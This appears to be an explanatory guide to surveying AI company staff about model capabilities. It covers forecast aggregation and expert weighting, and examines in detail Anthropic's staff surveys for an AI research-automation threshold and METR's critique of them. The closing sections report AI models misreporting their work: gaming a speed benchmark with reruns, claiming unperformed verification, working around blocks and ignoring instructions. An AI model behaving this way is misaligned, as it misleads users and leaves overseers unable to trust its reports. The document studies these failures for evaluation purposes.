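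The protection is also incomplete, because in this example someone who says "yes" has a 56% chance of having kept quiet, compared with 20% for a random colleague. The auditor should therefore still keep individual answers away from managers. A physical die is better than one on a company website, because staff may suspect that the website records the roll.

Some people won't follow the rules. Someone who rolls a 1 may refuse to say "yes" to something they didn't do. If one in ten respondents says "no" regardless, the estimate in the example falls from 20% to about 15%. In a 2005 meta-analysis of studies that could check answers against the truth, Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues found that 38% of answers were still wrong with randomised response, compared with 49% with other methods.

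A list question is easier to explain than the die method. A random half of the staff see four harmless statements, such as "I worked at a weekend last month", and say only how many are true for them. The other half see the same four plus the sensitive one. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.1, about 20% of staff kept quiet. Nobody has to lie or roll a die, but with 100 people in each half and typical variation in the answers, the margin of error is close to 28 percentage points. The list method needs well over a thousand respondents to match the die method's precision.

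Both methods produce only a percentage, so the auditor still needs interviews to learn what the concerns were, whether they were justified and what frightened people. At a large company, it makes sense to use the die for one question in an all-staff survey, publish the percentage, and then invite people to talk to someone outside the company. If the figure were 20%, some might come forward because they would know that about one colleague in five had done the same.

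## Combining the answers and checking them against events

Suppose four employees put the probability of the same disaster at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 20%. Their company could truthfully report an average of 7.8%, 5.5% or 2.3%, depending on how it combined the answers. If its safety policy required extra precautions above 5%, only the first two averages would trigger them, so the organiser should choose the method before seeing the answers.

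### Three averages of four answers

The mean (7.8%) makes sense if you think one of the four people is right but have no idea which. High answers dominate it. The person who says 20% contributes five percentage points, so the mean can't fall below 5% even if the other three say 0%. Means have an advantage when staff divide 100% between several scenarios, because the mean probabilities also total 100%, while medians often don't. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses means for such questions and medians for most others.

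The median (5.5%) is halfway between the two middle answers. It doesn't depend on how extreme the other two are, which protects the result from typing errors and from a colleague who exaggerates to influence it. But the person with the extreme answer may be the only one who saw the failed test.

For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability *p* to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the four odds together, takes the fourth root and converts the result back:

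odds = (0.001001 × 0.010101 × 0.1111 × 0.25)^(1/4) = 0.02302

probability = 0.02302 / 1.02302 = 2.25%, or about 2.3%

This method treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as about as large as the step from 1% to 10%, so it suits answers that differ by factors of ten. But a single answer of 0% makes the combined result zero, so the interviewer has to ask anyone who answers 0% for the smallest figure they would defend.

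The three averages react very differently when one person changes their mind:

| Method | Original answers | Lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.01% | Highest rises from 20% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.8% | 7.8% | 17.8% |
| Median | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 1.3% | 3.5% |

The organiser can also give more weight to people who have forecast well before. With weights of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the mean is 2.9% if the people with the lowest answers have the best records, and 13% if the people with the highest answers do. This weighting only helps if past accuracy predicts accuracy on the current question.

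### When to publish the spread

An average is misleading when the answers come from two camps. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median was 20% among the worried experts and 0.12% among the sceptics. The mean of those two figures is 10% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%, but neither represents what either camp thinks. A report can give both medians instead without taking more space.

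Forecasts also vary widely in less divided groups. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a monthly survey that Murphy and colleagues run for FRI, and 339 experts had taken part by late 2025. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, but a quarter of the experts said 9% or less and a quarter said 30% or more. Across all questions that asked for a range, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the variation, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49%. A company that publishes only the median leaves out both the disagreement between experts and the uncertainty of each one.

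Murphy and colleagues combine the experts' full probability distributions with a weighted average. The middle half of the combined distribution for work hours runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. They warn that combining well-calibrated forecasts this way doesn't produce a well-calibrated result. The combined distribution tends to be too wide, because it adds the disagreement between experts to the uncertainty each expert has already expressed.

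If a policy threshold falls between the answers, or different ways of averaging them would lead to different decisions, the organiser should publish the spread alongside any average. With four anonymous respondents, the organiser can list all four answers if colleagues can't guess who gave which. For larger groups, the quartiles and the share of answers above the threshold are usually enough.

### Cooke's classical model

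The best-known way to weight experts by performance is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). It relies on seed questions, which are questions from the experts' field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know, but the experts don't. The procedure is:

1. Each expert answers about ten seed questions as well as the questions of interest. Every answer is a quantity, given as a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four bins, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.
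2. The analyst counts how often the true values fell in each bin and calculates 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ), where *N* is the number of seed questions, *sᵢ* is the share of true values in bin *i*, and *pᵢ* is the share that should be there. Comparing the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom gives the calibration score. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck.
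3. The analyst calculates an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question it is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where *rᵢ* is the share of the whole plausible range that bin *i* covers. If that range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04. The analyst then averages over the questions.
4. Each expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.
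5. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

Here is how it might work for three experts who each answer ten seed questions. Their misses are split evenly between too high and too low, and the information scores are invented.

| Expert | True values outside the 90% range | Calibration score | Information score | Weight before any cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
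| A | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 84% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 15% |
| C | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 2.5 | Under 1% |

Expert C gives much narrower ranges than Expert A but would need an information score about 460 times A's to get the same weight. Under this model, experts who are often wrong therefore gain little weight by being confident.

### Does it beat equal weights?

The evidence favours Cooke's model, though by less than it first appears. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when the same seed questions both set the weights and tested the result, which is an easy test to pass. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights did better in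 26.

The performance-weighted forecasts scored higher than the equally weighted ones on a measure that multiplies calibration by information, as the weighting model does. On the held-out questions, they were about twice as informative, but their calibration scores were about three quarters as high. A company mainly worried about unpleasant surprises might reasonably prefer the equally weighted forecasts, which are wider and better calibrated.

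Robert Clemen's *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) left out one seed question at a time and found no clear advantage for performance weights in 14 studies. Cooke objected that this test is unfair because leaving out a question raises the scores of the experts who got it badly wrong, which gives them extra weight in predicting it. The objection is sound, so Clemen's test is weak evidence against performance weights, but this doesn't show that the weights work.

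Luck also has a large effect on the weights. A perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely to get any calibration score from 0 to 1. If two such experts give equally narrow ranges, luck alone will give one of them more than three times the other's weight about a third of the time. The model also doesn't adjust for copying, so two colleagues with identical answers count twice.

For a panel of AI company staff, the equally weighted forecast is the safer headline figure. The organiser can publish the performance-weighted forecast next to it. A large difference between the two is a reason to check which panellists account for it.

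### Seed questions for AI company staff

A good seed question resembles the real one, resolves within weeks and asks about a test whose results the respondents haven't seen. Staff at a frontier developer could forecast quantities like these:

- Of 40 programming problems that an outside group has just written, how many will the best public model solve at the first attempt?
- Of 30 research tasks that each take an engineer a day, how many will the company's newest model finish overnight without help?
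- How many attempts will an outside tester need to get the model to break a particular safety rule?
- What percentage of AI-written code changes will another team's reviewers send back in the next four weeks?
- How many working days late will another team finish the project it has promised for this month?

The first question is particularly useful because it involves no secrets, so outsiders can answer it too and be compared fairly with staff. For the other questions, the interviewer should ask respondents what they already know and drop any question whose result they have seen, since it would test their access to information rather than their judgement.

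A question makes a poor seed if the company itself decides the answer. AI Digest's 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. An OpenAI employee might have forecast this better, but only by being involved in the decision or knowing the people who made it.

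Accuracy on seed questions may also be a poor guide to how well someone forecasts catastrophe. In FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest between experts and superforecasters, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Seed questions can justify weighting people's forecasts of next year's capabilities, but nobody has shown that they can justify weighting forecasts of extinction.

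### How well people have forecast AI

The tournament's first results suggest that both groups underestimated AI. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, these are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
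|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better here, but all four results depend on how fast language models improved. The results would favour the experts by a factor of about 65 if they were independent, but by a factor closer to three if they are really one result. Across all 38 questions, which included climate technology and weapons, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance.

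The tournament also offers some support for pooling. The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but they didn't clearly beat a simple extension of the current trend. An organiser should calculate a trend forecast for every question that allows one, because a panel that can't beat it adds little.

People who follow AI closely have done better over a single year. Of the 421 forecasters in the AI Digest survey, most of those with AI experience had five years of it or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030. Their medians for the end of 2025 were mostly close:

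| Quantity | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

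Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. Epoch AI also points out that the revenue question gave an out-of-date starting figure, which may have lowered the forecasts. The organiser of a staff survey should check such figures on the day the survey opens.

FRI's expert panel did worse. In mid-2025 its median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. AI had reached 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd, who took part in the panel, had forecast 97% for 2030 but still expected such scores to take years longer than they did.

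The panel also gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by the end of 2027, and 60% by 2040. Todd reports that AI solved one in September 2026. The forecasts may still be scored as accurate, because some experts were forecasting when the prize would be awarded. They pointed out that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which made an early date almost impossible however good AI became. The question therefore needs to specify whether it is about AI solving a problem or about the prize being awarded.

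The panel's next forecasts soon looked doubtful too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. One question was about METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

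The same update produced the much-quoted dates of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) for artificial general intelligence. These dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that it exists, which the median respondent thought 80% likely. Someone who gave the experts' median answers would put the chance of it by 2050 at 40%, and at 50% only by the late 2050s.

Moving every forecast earlier to correct for these misses would be a mistake. They come from one period of unusually fast progress and are weak evidence about whether the next forecasts will be too slow. Forecasters in the tournament were also too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so experts don't always underestimate technology.

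### Do insiders forecast better?

Nobody has shown that frontier company staff forecast AI better than other experts do. FRI's panel is the most obvious source of evidence, but only 20 of its 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Murphy and colleagues compared industry members as a whole with computer scientists, economists and policy experts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The comparisons cover people's predictions but not their accuracy, and they group frontier developers' staff with everyone else in the industry.

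The panel's 20 insiders are too few to show whether insiders are more accurate than its other 319 experts. A study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the insiders were at least about 0.65 standard deviations more accurate. Detecting a difference of 0.18 standard deviations, like the one between the tournament's groups, would take about 480 people on each side.

The closest thing to favourable evidence is Todd's comparison of public forecasts. Todd concludes that, for the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. But chief executives aren't typical staff, they rarely state probabilities, and anyone judging their forecasts in hindsight can choose which remarks to count.

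One case shows how outsiders can be too dismissive. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said that his company was close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Experts who gave high forecasts often cited this remark, while those who gave low ones ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. The problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI, rather than DeepMind, produced a solution about 20 months after the remark. One good forecast doesn't establish a track record, but the insider's statement was more informative than the panel's median.

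A proper test would put the same questions to insiders, outside experts and superforecasters on the same day and compare their Brier scores. It would need dozens of questions on different subjects, some about the insiders' own company and some about its competitors. If insiders do better only on questions about their own company, their advantage comes from access rather than judgement. Giving some outsiders the internal results that insiders see, under a confidentiality agreement, would test this directly.

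AI systems could provide a cheap baseline for judging staff forecasts. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an FRI analysis in July 2026 found that AI forecasters matched superforecasters, and that an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, in September. These systems work largely from public information, so if staff can't beat one on questions about their own company's next model, their private knowledge isn't improving their forecasts.

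### How much evidence 20 colleagues provide

Twenty colleagues have read the same internal messages and listened to the same chief executive, so when one of them is wrong, the others are probably wrong in the same direction. The formula for correlated views in the section on choosing whom to ask also works for correlated errors, and it shows how little a large group from one company adds:

| Correlation between errors | 20 colleagues are worth | Any number of colleagues is worth at most |
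|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 experts | 10 experts |
| 0.3 | 3.0 experts | 3.3 experts |
| 0.5 | 1.9 experts | 2 experts |

If colleagues' forecast errors have a correlation of 0.3, surveying another thousand of them would add almost no information. Spreading the interviews across companies helps more. If the correlation is 0.3 within a company but 0.1 between companies, five people from each of four companies provide as much information as 5.4 independent experts.

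The analyst can use seed questions to estimate how many independent experts a group of colleagues is worth, by dividing the individuals' average squared error by the average squared error of the group's mean answer. If the group's figure is a third of the individuals', the 20 colleagues are worth about three independent experts. Ten seed questions give only a rough estimate, but it is better than assuming that everyone is independent.

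Correlation also affects how confident the pooled answer should be. Suppose four people start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence that moves them to 70%. Their combined evidence justifies a probability of about 97%, because the odds multiply to (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. If all four read the same memo, the right answer is still 70%. Forecasting researchers sometimes push a pooled forecast towards 0% or 100% to allow for separate evidence, but an organiser shouldn't do this with people from one team unless those people can give different reasons for their forecasts.

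### Asking the same people again

Most of the important forecasts won't resolve for years, but repeating the survey can test them sooner. If staff bring their dates forward every time, they could have predicted the next change and should already have made it. A single revision may be a response to news, but four in the same direction suggest that staff are reacting too slowly.

People can also react too strongly to new evidence. Suppose an employee gives an event a 30% chance, then 60%, then 20%, then 50%. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) shows how to check this. If someone responds correctly to evidence, the squared changes in their probability p should add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p). This employee's squared changes add up to 0.34, but p(1 − p) has risen from 0.21 to 0.25. One person might show this pattern after an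 eventful year, but if the whole staff show it, their answers contain a lot of noise.

It matters that the same people answer each time. Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 safety staff give a catastrophe a 30% chance and the other 80 give it 5%, for a mean of 10%. If half of those 20 resign, the mean falls to 7.8% although nobody has changed their mind. The problem also occurs outside companies, as FRI's panel lost 23% of its expert responses between the first and second surveys.

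For its 2026 update, FRI compared answers only from the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier. Both times, they rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Individual answers changed much more than the means did, with 15% of participants going up and 11% going down by more than one level. Repeating the question after two weeks, when little has happened, would show how much of this movement is noise.

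A company can link each person's surveys without using names by asking staff to create a private code they can work out again later, though colleagues can easily guess a code based on a birthday. Respondents should give their new answer before seeing their old one. The interviewer can then show them both answers and ask what changed. Staff who have left should also get the survey if they agree, because their departure may be related to their answers.

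## A staff survey used to rule out a dangerous capability, examined step by step

Early in 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could replace an entry-level researcher. Its automated tests were no longer enough to decide this, so it asked 16 members of its technical staff. The company reported that none of them thought the model could do the job, even with three months of improvements to the software around it. But five had first said that it could, and one of those five never directly said otherwise.

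Few staff surveys at frontier developers are as well documented as this one. METR read the questions, asked Anthropic what had happened and published a review, so outsiders can trace the result from the survey's title to the sentence that cites it in the company's report.

### Why the decision rested on 16 people

Anthropic's safety policy had a capability threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model reached if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives two reasons for monitoring this ability. AI that does AI research could speed up progress until the company's methods of assessing risk stopped working. The ability could also be an early sign that models can do research in other fields without supervision. If a model reached the threshold, the policy required Anthropic to protect the model under its ASL-3 security standard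 and explain how the company had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals.

Anthropic also had automated research tasks, on which a low score would show that a model fell short of an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one group of tasks, just above the 0.6 at which Anthropic stopped treating the result as reassuring. On another task it made code run 427 times faster, and Anthropic considered a 300-fold speedup equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic therefore wrote that its case against the capability was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and rested mainly on the survey. It also thought asking staff about real work might eventually prove more accurate than a fixed set of tasks.

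The immediate stakes were lower than they sound, because Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 protections and Anthropic, unsure about the threshold, chose to publish the analysis of harmful goals anyway. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) used the same survey to support a much larger claim, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

### What the respondents saw

The survey was called "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the next level of safeguards, and began by telling staff that it was "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". METR did not object to mentioning the purpose, but thought the title and this statement could make staff somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled ASL-4 out. The words "out or in" are balanced, so any effect probably came from respondents knowing that a "yes" would make extra work for their colleagues.

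The label on the main question's table was less balanced. It referred to abilities that an entry-level researcher (L4 in Anthropic's grading) would have and "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Someone who thought the model already had all the necessary abilities would have nothing to enter, and would see from the label that the organisers disagreed. METR rated the title, the opening and the label as minor problems.

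It rated the answer options as a significant problem. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". A respondent who thought the idea absurd had to choose the same option as one who put the probability just under 50%.

Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on power users, who know best what a model can do but may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. For Opus 4.6, the company deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. This gave a broader picture of the company's work, but some of these people may have had little experience with the model. The *Risk Report* adds that some of the use they described involved earlier versions.

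Lack of experience matters a lot when the question is what three months of better software could achieve. On the code task, an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) more than doubled the result of Anthropic's standard setup. Someone who had only used the standard setup could not have known that. METR was especially sceptical of estimates of a model's potential from people who had spent little time with it. It already doubted such surveys because of its 2025 trial, in which developers felt faster with AI but were slower.

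Respondents also judged replacement in their own area of work. The two who said the model could already replace an entry-level researcher may have been right about their own areas, even though the model couldn't do the job elsewhere in the company. Anthropic allowed for this by saying a model at the threshold should get many "yes" answers across most or all areas. But it set no number in advance, so nobody could say beforehand whether five out of 16 would be enough.

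### From five yeses to none

These were the first answers:

| Could Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher in your area? | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Unlikely, even with three months of improvements | 11 |
| Likely with three months of improvements | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic then contacted the five people in the last two rows. It said several of them had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a "yes", such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that it barely increased their own output. According to Anthropic, all five had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reconsidering.

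The inconsistencies were a good reason to talk to these people, and the SRI interview ends with a similar check. But Anthropic was wrong to contact only the people whose answers implied more risk. The other 11 could also have misunderstood the question, perhaps by imagining a more experienced researcher. Estimates of productivity uplift in the survey ranged from 30% to 700%, and Anthropic doesn't say who gave the highest. If it was one of the 11, that person's answers needed explaining too.

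Following up only with people who answered "yes" lowers the count even when nobody feels pressured. Suppose 20 of 100 employees believe the model could do the job, but a quarter of believers and a quarter of non-believers misread the question and tick the wrong answer. The survey then records 35 yeses, 20 of them mistaken. Following up with those 35 people removes the mistakes and leaves 15 yeses. The organiser never contacts the five believers who ticked "no" by mistake, so the final figure is 15% instead of 20%.

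METR's worry about pressure in such conversations comes on top of this, though it rated the follow-up as only a minor problem.

METR found that the published result also counted a missing answer as a "no". The *Risk Report* said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be a good reason to discard the original "yes", but it doesn't show how the person would have answered the intended question. The accurate result was 15 answers of "below 50%" and one missing answer.

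METR rated the error as significant. The affected answer came from one of the few people who had seen more risk than the company did, though one answer in 16 hardly changes the percentage. METR also noticed that the survey asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffold, while the *Risk Report* left out "modest". Someone who thought only a complete rebuild would make the model good enough could have answered "no", and the report would have counted that person as ruling out the rebuild too.

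METR expected Anthropic to correct both points and published two versions of its review in May, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed the corrections.

### What 15 answers of "below 50%" can support

All 15 respondents could have given the same answers whether they all believed the chance was 1% or all believed it was 45%. A 1% chance would nearly justify the words "very low". At 45%, a company that relied on the same result for three models would have an 83% chance of being wrong about at least one, if the three were independent.

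It might seem that the number of respondents makes up for the vague options. If Anthropic had chosen the 15 at random, and a share *p* of its whole technical staff would have said "yes", the chance of getting no yeses would be (1 − p)¹⁵. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 18%:

1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 0.18

With 95% confidence, the result would therefore rule out only shares above 18%. At a company with 1,000 technical staff, up to 180 could have thought the model likely to qualify. Lowering the limit to 5% would require 59 randomly chosen people to all say "no".

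Even the 18% figure makes the survey look stronger than it is, because Anthropic didn't choose its respondents at random and the number of yeses fell to zero only after the follow-up. Five of the 16 respondents first answered yes, which in a random sample would be compatible with anywhere from 11% to 59% of all staff answering yes.

The 50% in the answer option is an upper limit on the probability each person assigned, and the 18% is an upper limit on the share of people who held a particular belief. Neither is the probability that Opus 4.6 met the threshold. To estimate that probability from the answers, you need to know how staff would answer if the model could do the job.

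Even if the model could do the job, some staff would say "unlikely" because they had seen it fail or had hardly used it. Assume that half would, and that everyone would say "unlikely" if the model couldn't do the job. If the 15 people had formed their views independently, they would all say "unlikely" about a capable model only once in 33,000 surveys, so the result would settle the question. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their answers provide only about as much evidence as those of two independent people, who would both miss a capable model one time in four. An analyst who started with a 20% chance that the model qualified should lower it only to about 6%.

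The figures of 50%, 0.5 and 20% are all guesses, and Anthropic published nothing that would improve on them. More precise answers from staff would only clarify what they believe. The company would also need to learn how often its staff miss what a model can do, for instance by asking them to predict test results before it runs the tests.

### Why METR agreed with the conclusion anyway

METR judged the evidence in the *Risk Report* inadequate, but agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR based this on its own tests of what the model could do and on months of use by people outside Anthropic, during which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic also sent METR examples of the model's mistakes and further data on its abilities. METR found these useful but still needed the outside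 evidence.

Without the evidence from months of public use, METR would probably have disagreed with the report and rated some of the problems as critical. Anyone running a similar survey before a release won't have that evidence. The company will have only its tests and its staff, so if the tests can no longer show whether a model has the dangerous capability, the survey has to be good enough to base the decision on.

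Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in Anthropic's argument. One was the *Risk Report*'s assumption that AI research serves as an early warning for research in every other dangerous field. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it, such as a comparison of models' and experts' performance in several fields.

The other, more serious gap was that a model can speed researchers up enormously without replacing them. METR's example was an AI that writes the code, runs the experiments and analyses the results while humans choose the direction. Every respondent could correctly say that such a model isn't a drop-in replacement, and progress could still accelerate dangerously. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" on whether the absence of full automation was enough to call the risk low.

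### A better questionnaire

METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, a description of how much access respondents had to the model, and a lower option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". It said staff could also give a percentage. Asking for a percentage is better, because if the company only adds the new option, someone who puts the chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 45% will still tick the same box.

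The survey could be called "What Claude Opus 4.6 can do in your work". Its introduction could say that the answers will help decide which safeguards the model needs, and that the company wants to hear about both abilities and failures. The survey should then ask how many hours the respondent has used the final version and for what, followed by the main question:

> Think of the entry-level (L4) research or engineering job you know best. Suppose that five engineers spend the next three months improving the tools around Claude Opus 4.6, without retraining the model. It then gets ten week-long assignments typical of that job. It can ask a manager the questions an L4 would ask, but nobody corrects its work. What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the manager accepts at least eight of the ten with no more changes than an L4's work usually needs?

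"Five engineers" replaces "modest", which respondents could interpret as anything from one person's spare time to a new department. Five engineers and eight assignments are arbitrary figures, and the company could choose others as long as every respondent gets the same ones. Each answer should appear with the respondent's job, so that averaging doesn't hide a 70% from someone who maintains infrastructure among 2% answers from people who design experiments. Anyone who answers below 3% should get a second question with finer options.

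The three-month deadline also lets the company check the answers. In April Anthropic judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, was not close to replacing its researchers, so Opus 4.6 with better tools presumably wasn't either. But the original answers don't show which respondents were nearly certain of this and which saw nearly even odds. If the survey had asked for percentages, someone who gave replacement a 1% chance would have a Brier score of 0.0001 and someone who gave it 45% would have 0.2025, and Anthropic would have a first piece of evidence about whom to listen to next time.

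The company should also write down the follow-up rule before it sends out the survey:

> After the survey closes, a person with no role in the launch decision interviews every respondent for ten minutes, using the same script. The interviewer reads out the definition, asks what the respondent had in mind and asks for the probability again. We will publish the answers from before and after these interviews, and count anyone who doesn't answer as missing.

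For 16 people this takes less than three hours. In a survey of several hundred people, the organiser could talk to a random sample of those who gave low answers and the same proportion of those who gave high ones.

Finally, the company needs to decide in advance what it will do with the result. It could commit to running the ten assignments if the median probability is above 5%, or if anyone still says more than 50% after the conversation. This rule would let a lone dissenter trigger the test without being able to block a launch alone.

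### The survey for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic asked 18 people about its next frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It reports that one thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on the scaffold. This time the company published the answers without following up on them.

That was an improvement, but Anthropic added that the numbers would probably go down after a clarifying conversation, "as they did in the last model release". They went down for Opus 4.6 because the company spoke only to people who had said "yes". Such conversations can't raise the count, so the earlier fall is poor evidence of what a fair follow-up would find.

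The published results rose from 0 out of 16 for Opus 4.6 to 5 out of 18 for Mythos Preview. It is fairer to compare the answers given before any follow-up, which were 31% for Opus 4.6 and 28% for Mythos Preview, assuming that the one and the four are different people. That share hardly changed, yet Anthropic measured gains for Mythos Preview that were above the previous trend. Staff may have raised their standards as the models improved, or the surveys may have been too small to detect a change. With samples of 16 and 18, the difference between the two shares has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, so only a very large change would have shown up.

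Anthropic described the result as consistent with Mythos Preview not being a drop-in replacement. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos the System Card*, objected that this was the wrong question. A survey can rule out a capability only if its results would be surprising for a model that had it. Five positive answers out of 18 wouldn't be very surprising for a model that could do the job in some parts of the company.

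By then the answer mattered less, because Anthropic had changed the threshold. Under the revised policy, a model met the threshold if it could substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerated progress, for example by doubling its pace. Replacing every entry-level researcher would not be enough to meet the first condition.

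### Failures instead of opinions

The main reason Anthropic gave for its decision on Mythos Preview was that staff had used the model extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who applies the policy, made this qualitative judgement from conversations with employees and from watching research at the company. Anthropic admitted that the basis for the judgement was hard to show to outsiders.

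The company was therefore still relying on what its staff said, but with less of a record. The survey had a fixed question and a known number of respondents, whereas nobody outside the company knows whom the officer spoke to, what they were asked or how many disagreed.

Anthropic published examples of the model's failures so that readers could judge for themselves. In one, Mythos Preview was supposed to make some code faster. It ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly reruns of identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as its new best result. In another, it wrote a tutorial that still contained errors after the user had twice asked it to check the facts.

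These examples are more informative than a survey answer of "unlikely", because a reader can ask whether a competent junior researcher would do the same. But the company picked them to illustrate the model's limits, and a list of failures doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Later system cards continued in this direction. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has five examples of shortcomings under AI research and development, and no heading for a staff survey.

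For Claude Mythos 5, in June, Anthropic drew its examples from 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version and said how common each type of failure was:

| What the model did | Cases out of 886 |
|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 |
| Reported work as done or checked when it wasn't | 16 |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 |
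| Invented details it had never observed | 3 |

In one case the model told a user that it had verified a workflow "end-to-end" without running it, and the workflow failed as soon as the user tried it. Counts of such failures don't depend on anybody's memory or willingness to speak, but Anthropic used Claude to find the failures, so the counts leave out any that Claude didn't recognise. It also isn't obvious that 41 unverified guesses in 886 uses show that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher, because you would need to know how often junior researchers do the same.

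An interviewer could combine the two kinds of evidence by asking staff to review a random sample of the 886 cases, including successes, and say whether they would have accepted each piece of work from an entry-level colleague. Staff would then be judging actual work instead of forecasting what engineers might achieve in three months.

### METR's review of the August report

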